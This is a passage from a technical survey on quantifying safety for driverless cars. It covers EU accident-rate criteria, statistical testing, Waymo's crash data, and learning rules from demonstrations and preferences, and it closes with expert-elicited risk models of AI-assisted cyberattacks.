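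*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, traces the figure to combined EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The figure counts everyone killed in a crash involving the vehicle, inside or outside it. Neither the footnote nor the guidance's appendix on safety targets shows the calculation, so a reader can't tell which years or average speeds were used.

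Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that such a figure, based on combined data, doesn't separate careful drivers from drunk or distracted ones or describe any particular service. The guidance therefore suggests comparing a robotaxi with taxis and a driverless shuttle with buses. Where the data are too coarse for that, it allows expert judgement.

### How much the baseline moves

*Safety validation of automated road transport systems* (Lanaud, 2022) calculates death rates per kilometre for human-driven vehicles in France, partly to inform the EU regulation. It does not convert them to hourly rates, because that requires strong assumptions about speed. The table below converts them using round, assumed speeds, to show roughly how they compare with 10⁻⁷ per hour. It also includes national averages quoted in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen,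 2024): one death per 192 million miles in the UK and one per 74 million in the US.

| Human-driven baseline | Deaths per km | Assumed speed | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| French motorways, 2012–2018 | 1.15 × 10⁻⁹ | 100 km/h | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| French national roads, 2012–2018 | 5.71 × 10⁻⁹ | 70 km/h | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| French urban buses and coaches, 2012–2019 | 3.96 × 10⁻⁸ | 20 km/h | 7.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
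| UK, all roads | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 40 km/h | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| US, all roads | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 40 km/h | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

At these speeds, the EU's figure is close to the death rate on French motorways and about an eighth of the rate for French city buses. A manufacturer of driverless shuttles that chose the bus rate as its criterion could allow about eight times as many deaths per hour as the footnote suggests.

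Part of that gap comes from how Lanaud calculated the rates. The motorway rate divides all deaths by the distance that all vehicles travelled. The bus rate includes every death in a crash involving a bus, but only the distance that buses travelled. Data on a driverless fleet resemble the bus figures, so comparing them with an all-vehicle rate makes the fleet look more dangerous than it is. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, illustrates the error with national figures for 2022. About 5.9 million reported crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, so this comparison would inflate a fleet's relative crash rate by a factor of about 1.8.

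The rate also depends on which years are used. Over the last three years of Lanaud's data, the motorway rate was 25% higher than the average for the whole period, and the bus rate was 35% lower. The bus rate may have fallen only because the distance surveys became more complete. Bus operators fill them in voluntarily, and the recorded distance grew more than 2.5-fold between 2017 and 2019 while the number of accidents stayed about the same.

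Death rates from bus crashes also vary widely between places. In six of 30 French urban areas, nobody died in a bus crash in eight years, while the worst area had 3.6 times the average rate.

Finally, the French data include only accidents known to the police. This should hardly affect the count of deaths, but *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, estimates that a third of injury crashes in the US go unreported. If 32% are missing from the French data, the true injury rate is 1.47 times the recorded one.

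The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) raised some of these problems when the regulation was still a draft. It warned that using decades-old national data on different vehicles to set the criteria for automated valet parking could make roads less safe. It asked for recent data on the same service and area, for criteria stricter than present performance, and for serious injuries to count as well as deaths. It also argued that authorities should set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers should show that they meet it.

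The objection to old data is hard to answer, because a car that only matches the drivers of 20 years ago may be worse than today's drivers. The 2026 amendment moves slightly towards ETSC's position on who sets the criteria. The approval authority now sets the pass and fail criteria for valet parking tests, but the manufacturer still proposes the criterion for the overall accident rate.

Even perfect data would not settle which principle to use. The EU compares driverless vehicles with existing ones. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, describe an alternative from railway engineering. It allows one technical system to add at most a twentieth of the natural death rate of ten-year-olds, the age at which that rate is lowest. With recent German data, this gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per person per year. Somebody who rode for an hour a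 day in a car at the EU's figure could face up to 15 times that risk. (The actual risk would be lower, since some of the people killed would be outside the car.)

### Thirty million hours without a death

Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at a constant rate λ per hour, independently of each other. The probability of having none in *T* hours is exp(−λ*T*). To reject a rate of λ at 95% confidence, this probability has to be at most 0.05:

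*T* = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Showing with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes about 30 million hours of driving without an accident, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. The EU still limits each driverless model to 1,500 registrations a year, except for valet parking. If 1,500 cars each drove ten hours a day, they would need about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours.

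One fatal crash raises the requirement to 47 million hours, and two raise it to 63 million. A car whose true rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of driving 30 million hours without a fatal crash, and even a car whose rate is a tenth of the limit has a 26% chance of failing that test.

The calculation also relies on assumptions that driverless fleets may not satisfy:

- The test hours must resemble future use. Thirty million hours in dry, sunny cities say little about snow.
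- The crashes must be independent. Koopman and Widen point out that a faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could affect hundreds of cars at once. If 10,000 cars collect the hours in one year, they may never meet a fleet-wide problem that occurs once in five years.
- The rate must stay constant, which means that the car being approved must be the car that did the driving.

Software updates violate the last assumption. If engineers treat each version as a new car, the count of test hours restarts at zero with every update. With monthly updates, a company would need about 42,000 cars driving day and night to collect 30 million hours per version.

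Companies therefore pool the versions, but a pooled rate can hide a bad update. Suppose 90% of a fleet's hours were driven with software that causes 0.5 deaths per ten million hours, and the latest 10% with software that causes five. The average is 0.95, just within the EU's figure, although the current version's rate is five times that figure.

Testing parts of the system separately can reduce the amount of driving required. Suppose a crash happens only if the camera and the radar both make a dangerous error in the same hour, and each sensor makes such an error in one hour out of 3,200. If the errors are independent, the combined rate is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, and 10,000 hours without an error are enough to support each sensor's figure. Ciuffo and colleagues list this kind of decomposition among the acceptable methods if the system's design supports the claim of independence.

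Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that nobody can test software for long enough to establish failure rates this low. Running several versions of a program in parallel doesn't solve the problem, because the combined failure rate then depends on how often the versions fail together, and measuring that takes as long as testing the whole system. The same applies to the two sensors if a shared cause, such as fog, can make both fail.

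Junietz and colleagues conclude that no manufacturer can prove before launch that its driverless cars have an acceptable accident rate, and they recommend monitoring the cars closely afterwards. They point out that each new generation of airliners started with a higher fatal accident rate than older generations, but had the lowest rate after five to ten years. That supports monitoring, but it also means the first passengers took a greater risk than they would have in an older aircraft.

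### What Waymo's record can show

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. If its cars average 25 km/h including stops, that is about 17 million hours, a little over half of the 30 million required by the rule of three for a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The American death rate is higher, so testing against it takes less driving. At one death per 74 million miles, one would expect 3.7 deaths in 271.3 million miles. The probability of no deaths would be 2.6%, so a record without deaths would be significant evidence of a lower rate. A record with one death would not be, because the probability of at most one is 12%. But even a fleet with an 80% lower death rate would have about a 50% chance of at least one death over that distance. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, so it is a poor baseline for city taxis. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough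 to compare deaths, and counts them together with serious injuries.

Injury crashes are hundreds of times more common than deaths, so they give an answer much sooner. The human baseline on the streets where Waymo operates is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and 800,000 miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. The following counts, calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages, include crashes that other drivers caused:

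| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The reduction in injury crashes is far too large to be chance. Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about, but the reduction would still be 74% without that correction.

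The serious-injury result is less precise because it is based on only three crashes. The 95% range for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains a police report confirming the severity, so the count may rise. If it rose to six, the reduction would be 90%.

Location is a more important source of error. In Waymo's baselines, the human injury-crash rate is 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts for location by giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for time of day. The comparison also excludes freeways.

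IIHS checked Waymo's record independently, using about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its researchers first judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The reduction for all police-reportable crashes was 68% overall, but 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. Nobody could do the same check for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

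Deaths may not have fallen by the same 82% as injuries, because the mix of crashes has changed. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections are down 96%, but its rear-end injury crashes are down only 48%. Deaths will have fallen by more than 82% if the types of crash that remain are less deadly than average, and by less if they are deadlier. In Waymo's simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest a large benefit, but the simulations can't cover new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

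### Adding driving to a prior claim

The rule of three doesn't use anything engineers knew before road testing began. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would, but it requires a probability for every possible accident rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), requires much less detail.

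In a simple version, the engineers state only their confidence θ that the rate is at or below some goal *g*, which is stricter than the limit *L* they have to demonstrate. Many different sets of prior probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. In this worst case, the rate is exactly *g* with probability θ, and otherwise just above *L*. After *T* hours without a fatal crash, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least:

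θ exp(−*gT*) / [θ exp(−*gT*) + (1 − θ) exp(−*LT*)]

With a limit of 10⁻⁷ and a goal of 10⁻⁸, reaching 95% confidence takes:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Hours without a fatal crash |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8 million |

To reach 95% confidence, engineers who start at 90% need 8 million hours of driving, a quarter of what those who start at 50% need. But if they should have started at 50%, the same driving would justify only about 68% confidence. The prior confidence comes from design reviews, simulations and expert judgement, and the tests of expert panels give little reason to assume that a stated 90% is accurate.

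The prior claim also has to be stricter than the limit. If the engineers claim only that they are 90% sure the rate is at or below the limit of 10⁻⁷, then in the worst case the true rate is either exactly at the limit or slightly above it. No amount of driving can distinguish the two, so their confidence stays at 90%.

A similar argument lets engineers apply evidence from one software version to the next. If they are 95% confident in the old version and 90% confident that the update didn't make it worse, they can be at least 85% confident in the new one. After several updates, little confidence remains unless they also collect driving data from the new versions.

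### The case against a single death rate

Koopman and Widen accept that driverless cars should cause no more harm overall than human drivers do, but they argue that this isn't enough, because total harm can fall while risk shifts from one group to another. They quote an example by the researcher Noah Goodall, in which driverless cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but pedestrians, who gain nothing from the cars, are worse off. Many people would also object if the remaining deaths came from cars rolling through stop signs, since a human driver who did that would be negligent.

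Judging the software by total deaths can also credit it with the benefits of other equipment. Suppose driverless cars have 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same cars might be even safer with a human driver. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

Neither problem seems to explain Waymo's results. Injury crashes are down 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, so Waymo hasn't reduced the total by shifting risk onto them. Waymo also cites an insurance study over 25 million miles, in which it had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent models.

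The main argument for relying on the total is that delaying safer cars leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it depends on being able to tell whether a car is slightly safer. A fleet would have to drive billions of miles before anyone could detect a 10% reduction in deaths.

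The EU regulation also sets requirements beyond the total. It forbids a car from protecting people outside it less than those inside, and it includes tests that an authority can run before any car is sold. In towns, for instance, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. ETSC objected that people often cross faster than that.

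## Specifications learned from demonstrations and preferences

People wrote the EU's rule about pedestrians, including its 60 km/h and 5 km/h figures. Engineers can also infer such rules from demonstrations (recordings of people doing a task) or from preferences (people's choices between recordings). The analysts who tuned ACAS X used a simple form of the preference method when they chose between candidate tables. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), an overview, treats writing and learning as the two main ways to obtain a temporal-logic specification.

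Take a rule for a driverless car that approaches a pedestrian crossing: while somebody is on the crossing, stay behind the stop line and drive no faster than 30 km/h. Three things in it could be learned:

- The form: that the rule concerns the line and the speed, and applies only while somebody is crossing.
- The numerical limit of 30 km/h.
- The weights between the parts, such as how much an extra metre before the line counts against driving 1 km/h slower.

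A speed limit learned from demonstrations describes how the demonstrators drive and doesn't show which speeds are dangerous. Suppose five careful drivers approach an occupied crossing at top speeds of 22, 24, 25, 27 and 29 km/h. Any limit of 29 km/h or higher fits these recordings, and a program that picks the lowest one gets 29. If the next driver is like the first five, there is a one-in-six chance that they will exceed that limit.

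### Bayesian inference of rules

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, build specifications from three templates: conditions that must always hold, tasks that must eventually be finished, and tasks that must happen in a certain order. For the car, these could be "never enter an occupied crossing", "reach the far side" and "slow down before reaching the line". The method works as follows:

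1. The engineers list the candidate conditions and tasks.
2. They assign prior probabilities. Each candidate of the first two kinds has an 80% chance of being in the specification.
3. The program scores each specification against the demonstrations. Each extra rule doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies the whole specification, and any violation brings a large penalty.
4. The program draws 10,000 samples of possible specifications and reports the most probable.

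Each demonstration that obeys an extra rule doubles the support for that rule, so ten demonstrations multiply it by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, and the method finds strict rules quickly. The doubling comes from treating every combination of kept and broken rules as equally likely, and the researchers set the penalty by hand.

They tested the method on 71 demonstrations by six people who set a dinner table without touching a centrepiece. With one prior, the correct specification was always among the five most probable. With another, the top-ranked specification included a false rule that the fork goes down before the spoon. People broke that rule in only four of the 71 demonstrations, but under the stated penalty, four violations should have outweighed the gain from an extra rule, so the sampling may have missed the better specification.

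Shah and colleagues say that extra ordering rules restrict the robot without making it behave incorrectly. That is reasonable for a robot laying out cutlery, but a car that had learned never to cross the centre line, because no demonstrator needed to, might fail to swerve around a child.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, replace the hand-set penalty with a comparison against random behaviour. Let *q* be the share of *N* demonstrations that satisfy a rule, and *r* the probability that random actions satisfy it. If *q* is at least *r*, the rule's score is:

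exp( *N* [ *q* ln(*q*/*r*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*)) ] )

Suppose five drivers all stay behind the line, and random driving would do so 10% of the time. The rule "stay behind the line" then scores 10⁵, or 100,000. A speed limit of 200 km/h, which random driving satisfies 95% of the time, scores only 1.3. If one of the five drivers crosses the line, the first score falls to about 900, so the method tolerates some mistakes. Now suppose all five drivers also stopped at least two metres before the line, which random driving does 5% of the time. A rule requiring this scores 3.2 million. The strictest rule that fits the demonstrations scores highest, even if the drivers did not intend to follow it.

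In their experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a charger without touching lava, and to dry off first if it got wet. Five demonstrations were enough to pick the drying rule out of 930 candidates in about 95 seconds. A follow-up by Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, identifies tasks from one or two expert demonstrations.

### Constraints inferred from what people avoid

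Random driving is a crude baseline, because real drivers are trying to get somewhere. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the demonstrator's goal is known and look for what the demonstrator avoids on the way to it. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's goals, expressed as a reward function, from their behaviour.)

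1. Engineers build an MDP of the task without the unknown constraint, with a reward such as a short travel time.
2. The program calculates which routes a driver would probably take in that model.
3. For each candidate constraint, it adds up the probability of the routes that the constraint would forbid. It discards any candidate that even one demonstration violates.
4. It adopts the constraint that forbids the most probability, and repeats until another one would improve the fit too little.

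If 90% of unconstrained drivers would drive straight over the occupied crossing and no demonstrator does, then adding a constraint that forbids it makes each demonstration ten times as likely as it was without the constraint.

In a simulated grid of 81 squares, the program found most of the constraints from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because few paths to the goal would have included that move even if it were allowed. A second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The program correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the blocked squares and marked three free squares as blocked.

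Later versions relax the assumptions. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) allows actions to have chance outcomes and estimates how much risk the demonstrator accepts. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) drops the assumptions of earlier methods that all experts are of one type and that their reward is known. It sorts demonstrations into groups with different preferences, while learning constraints that all the groups share. Hurried and relaxed drivers could then both contribute evidence about the crossing. *DRIVE* (2025) uses expert driving to learn soft constraints, which a car may break for a penalty, and plans with them.

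### Weights learned from choices

In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) leave the rules to experts and learn only the weight of each rule. They write the rules in signal temporal logic, which measures both whether a run breaks a rule and the margin by which it does or doesn't. When a run has to satisfy several rules, its score is its smallest weighted margin.

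Suppose a run's score is its smallest weighted margin. Run A stops 4 m before the line and peaks at 28 km/h, 2 km/h under the limit. Run B stops 3 m before the line and peaks at 25 km/h, 5 km/h under the limit. With equal weights, A scores 2 and B scores 3, so B ranks higher. If a passenger prefers A, doubling the weight on speed raises A's score to 4 and leaves B's at 3. Raising the weight on speed makes the weighted speed margin larger, so the distance margin is more often the smallest and sets the score. Equal weights are not neutral, since they treat a metre as worth 1 km/h.

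A run that rolls 1 m past the line has a margin of −1. Every weight is positive, so the run's score stays negative and it can't rank above A or B, whatever passengers prefer.

Karagulle and colleagues tested this in two simulated scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, with eight participants each. Each participant chose between the runs in 50 pairs, all of which obeyed the rules. The program tried 1,000 random sets of weights on 35 pairs and predicted the other 15. For comparison, the researchers trained two standard methods, a Bradley–Terry model and a support vector machine. Both receive the unweighted rule score as one of their inputs, but nothing forces them to rank a legal run above an illegal one. They also tested, with one participant's data, how often each method ranked a run that stops at the sign above one that doesn't:

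| Method | Correct predictions, stop sign | Correct predictions, crossing | Ranks the legal run higher, trained on legal runs only | The same, with 50 legal–illegal pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% | 100% |

With so few people, the rates of correct predictions differ too little to show that one method predicts better. The comparison of legal and illegal runs matters more. After training only on legal driving, the standard methods usually ranked the illegal run above the legal one. The 100% for the learned weights follows from the mathematics, so it isn't an experimental finding.

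The strongest successor is *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025). It replaces random trials of weights with a standard solver, which can find the weights that fit the most choices if it has enough time. Taking logarithms makes this possible by turning products of weights and margins into sums. In a robot navigation test with only five preferences, reversing one changed the robot's path. This shows that the method is responsive, but also that one careless answer can change the robot's behaviour.

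### The assumed level of human error

People don't always choose what they prefer, so most of these methods assume a pattern of mistakes. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference in their values:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*V*_A − *V*_B)))

A large *β* means people nearly always pick the better option, and a *β* of zero means they choose at random. If people choose a 3 m gap to a pedestrian over a 1 m gap 70% of the time, then *β* times the difference in value is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The same choices therefore give an inferred difference of 0.85 if *β* is 1, and 1.69 if *β* is 0.5, which assumes twice as much noise.

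*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that choice data reveal only the product of *β* and the scale of the values, so more choices of the same kind can't separate the two. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes the scale by requiring the weights to add up to 1. The data can then determine both the weights and the noise if the options differ in enough ways, but the scale is still a convention.

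Often the scale doesn't matter, because every value comes from the same choices and doubling them all changes no decision. It does matter when the planner compares a learned value with a number from elsewhere. For example, if the designers have set the penalty for slowing down to get the wider gap at 1, the car slows down when the learned difference is 1.69 but not when it is 0.85.

The noise level also affects how strongly demonstrations support a constraint. Scobee and Sastry leave *β* out of their formulas and assume that the scale of the reward already accounts for it. Suppose drivers can either stop or drive over the crossing, and the time saved by driving on adds 2 to the reward. The model then predicts that 88% would drive on without a ban, so seeing five drivers all stop makes a ban about 42,000 times as likely as no ban. If the time saved adds only 0.2, the model predicts that 55%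 would drive on, and the same five stops make a ban only 54 times as likely as no ban.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's choices between outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that researchers normally treat *β* as fixed, and proposes lowering it where biases probably distort people's judgement. This seems sensible, but somebody then has to judge where people are biased and by how much.

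Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases, including in a driving task, and found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the inference far more than the differences between the biases did. A program can also be wrong about which options people had. If a driver waits behind a parked van because oncoming traffic blocks the other lane, a program that doesn't know about the traffic may infer that the driver likes waiting. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that, at worst, such an error pushes the inference towards the opposite of the true reward.

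Theoretical results differ on how worrying this is. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model of human behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) also shows that small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors, but it identifies assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. These results are compatible because the assumptions exclude the worst case. To rely on the proportional bound in a safety argument, an engineer would have to show that the drivers in question satisfy the assumptions.

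### Why several specifications fit, and what careful drivers don't reveal

Even with a perfect model of human error, demonstrations rarely single out one specification. Scobee and Sastry give the extreme case of a reward of zero everywhere, which explains any demonstration because it makes all behaviour optimal. More realistically, suppose the driver stops whenever somebody is on the crossing, but in every recording the car ahead has stopped too. "Stop for pedestrians" and "stop when the car ahead stops" then fit equally well. More recordings like these wouldn't separate the two rules, but a single recording with a pedestrian on the crossing and no car ahead would.

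Shah and colleagues ran into this problem when learning a specification from 24 simulated air-combat exercises that an expert had marked as successes or failures. One objective was to lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft. The learned specification also required the attacking aircraft to release their weapons, which wasn't necessary but often happened in successful missions.

Asking people questions can help because the engineer chooses which situations to ask about. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) treats the answers as limits on the possible weights. Each answer rules out some weights, leaving a region where every point fits all the answers so far. Picking a single point would hide the remaining uncertainty, so it is more honest to keep the whole region. The engineer can then check whether every point in it leads to the same decision.

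Rare hazards are harder to learn from demonstrations, because careful people stay away from them. If a child runs out from behind a van on one drive in 10,000, a set of 500 recorded drives has about a 5% chance of including such a case. A larger set without violations gives only an upper bound, by the rule of three, on how often drivers break a rule. It doesn't show what they would do in a situation that never arose. If a driver always leaves a 3 m gap, the recordings don't show whether 1 m would be dangerous or merely uncomfortable.

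More data may not help Scobee and Sastry's method at all. Their program stops adding constraints when the next one would improve the fit by no more than 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. A constraint that forbids a share *s* of the expected routes improves the fit by −ln(1 − *s*), so *s* has to be at least 9.5%. With this threshold, the program never learns to forbid something that unconstrained drivers would do on one trip in 10,000, however many demonstrations it has. The researchers could lower the threshold, but in their tests this produced more false constraints.

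### Treating a stated objective as evidence

An objective that an engineer writes down can be wrong in a similar way, since the engineer has only certain situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot treat its stated objective as evidence about the intended one. They assume that designers tend to choose objectives that lead to good behaviour in the environment they tested. If *w* is a possible set of intended weights, its probability given the stated weights is proportional to:

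*P*(*w*) × exp(*β* *w*·*φ*) / *Z*(*w*)

*P*(*w*) is the prior probability, and *φ* measures what the robot does in the test environment when it follows the stated weights, such as how long it takes and how often it brakes hard. *Z*(*w*) corrects for intended weights that would make every possible behaviour score well. *β* again expresses how reliable the human is. In one approximation, the robot acts as if it had seen *β* demonstrations of the behaviour that the stated weights produce.

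Suppose the car's designers tested it only on dry roads and gave flooded roads a weight of zero. A weight of −100 would have produced the same driving in every test, so the tests support both weights equally. A planner that considers the worst plausible weights will avoid a flooded stretch before the crossing, even though its stated objective contains no penalty for flooded roads.

In the simulated experiments, the stated objective came from a grid of 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot then had to cross a grid with 5% lava. A robot that took the objective literally often drove into the lava when that was the shortest way. Robots using inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava when they had a sensor reading for each type of terrain. They also avoided it when they had only 50 raw measurements and no category for lava. The task was much harder for all methods when a classifier first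 sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues demonstrated the idea with simulated designers, and they acknowledge its limits. Their robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things. The method can't work unless the prior includes something close to the true objective, and it assumes that designers' errors aren't systematically biased. The researchers also had to make choices about the planner, such as which outcome to use as a reference point, and they picked the version that did best in a preliminary comparison.

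A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets designers write a separate objective for each test environment and combines them as independent pieces of evidence. For the car, one objective could cover dry roads and another flooded roads. This makes each objective easier to write, but an environment nobody thought of still contributes no evidence.

### Learned rules in new conditions

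Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give an example in which a rule carries over to a new map better than a reward. They learned a reward for reaching a charger while avoiding lava, and it worked on the original map. When they removed one charger, the same reward led the robot through lava, because the shorter path to the next charger now scored higher. A rule that forbids lava would still forbid it on the new map. This is a single constructed example, but the reason is general, since a reward lets a robot accept some lava to avoid a delay, which a rule doesn't allow.

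*Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) reports that constraints inferred on a coarse grid transferred well to the continuous motion of a simulated pendulum. This is useful for cars, whose positions and speeds are also continuous.

In the air-combat exercises, the learned specifications predicted less well on new data. They scored between 0.92 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect, on the exercises they were learned from, and between 0.67 and 0.88 on exercises held back from the learning. They still beat neural networks, which scored about 0.5.

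The 2025 method of Karagulle and colleagues learned weights from three Formula 1 races at Monza and predicted the order of finish in the 2025 race there. It put 85.3% of pairs in the right order on both the old races and the new one, counting cars that didn't finish. Without the clause about lap times, accuracy rose to 90.2% on the old races but fell to 64.7% on the new one, so someone who looked only at the fit to past data would have chosen the worse specification.

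### What the guarantees cover

The guarantees for these methods mostly concern behaviour given the learned rule. Scobee and Sastry prove that choosing constraints one at a time covers at least 63% as much probability as the best combination of the same size. This guarantee is about the search and holds even if every constraint found is false. Shah and colleagues' program gives a probability for each specification, which reflects uncertainty about the learning only if the candidates include the right one and the prior and penalty are reasonable. Hong and Bhatia bound the learning error directly, under assumptions about people.

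Karagulle and colleagues offer the most useful guarantee because they limit what learning can change. If the weights are wrong, a passenger gets an uncomfortable ride, but a run that breaks the rules still never ranks above one that follows them. Experts have to write those rules, and the guarantee doesn't cover their mistakes or the car's failures to detect things. The pedestrian is still in danger if 30 km/h is too fast for that crossing or the car doesn't detect them, even though the ranking is correct by the formula.

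When rules are learned, the total probability of harm has to account for the chance that they are wrong. Suppose a proof shows that a car following its learned rules has at most a 10⁻⁴ chance of causing harm, and engineers are 95% sure that the rules are right. If the wrong rules could make harm certain, the overall probability of harm could be as high as about 5%. Lowering that limit to 2 × 10⁻⁴ would take 99.99% confidence in the rules, far more than 71 table settings or 16 people walking around an obstacle can support.

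## Misuse of advanced AI: risk models built on elicited numbers

Analysts can check a learned driving rule against recorded driving, but they have hardly any records of disasters caused by people misusing advanced AI. They have to estimate the probability of such a disaster by combining smaller estimates, most of which come from experts. Cyberattacks are a natural place to start because AI already helps attackers and much of the damage can be measured in money.

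SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, has built one of the most detailed sets of models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states.

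### From the number of attackers to annual damage

Each model multiplies four factors:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

One scenario covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal and lock a company's data and demand money. Murray and colleagues estimate that, without useful AI, 10 criminal groups would each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt. They estimate that each success would cause about $0.8 million of damage. That comes to 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of damage a year.

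The 6.4% is the product of the chances of getting through each stage of an attack. The modellers estimated these chances from industry surveys, case histories and judgement, because attackers rarely publish their failures.

The damage figure is $650,000 for recovery plus $165,000 for the ransom. For the ransom, the modellers assumed that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. They got that average by multiplying a reported payment of $106,000 by the ratio of mean to median ransom demands in an earlier survey. Published averages for companies of all sizes ranged from about $550,000 to $3.9 million. The ransom is only a fifth of the damage, so doubling it would raise the total by 20%, whereas doubling the number of groups would double the total.

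As a check, they scaled up the groups' ransom income to the whole criminal trade and got about $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This mildly supports the ransom figures, but the check assumes that 3,000 people work in the trade, and it doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up most of the damage.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasoning, and the expert objected to all three. But they tested only one expert, and planted errors may be easier to spot than the modellers' own.

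### From test scores to changes in the factors

To include AI in the model, the modellers need to know how much each factor changes when attackers use an AI system of a given ability. They measure ability with two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

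The experts estimate each factor on the assumption that attackers have full access to an AI system and that a given task is the hardest the system can solve. They do this for five tasks of increasing difficulty. The ransomware model has ten factors to estimate, counting stages of the attack separately, so each expert gives 50 estimates. They follow the IDEA procedure, so they give a range with each best guess and can revise both after a discussion.

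The link between task and factor is sometimes weak. Neither benchmark tests negotiation with victims, for example, so the modellers tied ransom size to Cybench because it includes cryptography. They acknowledge that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

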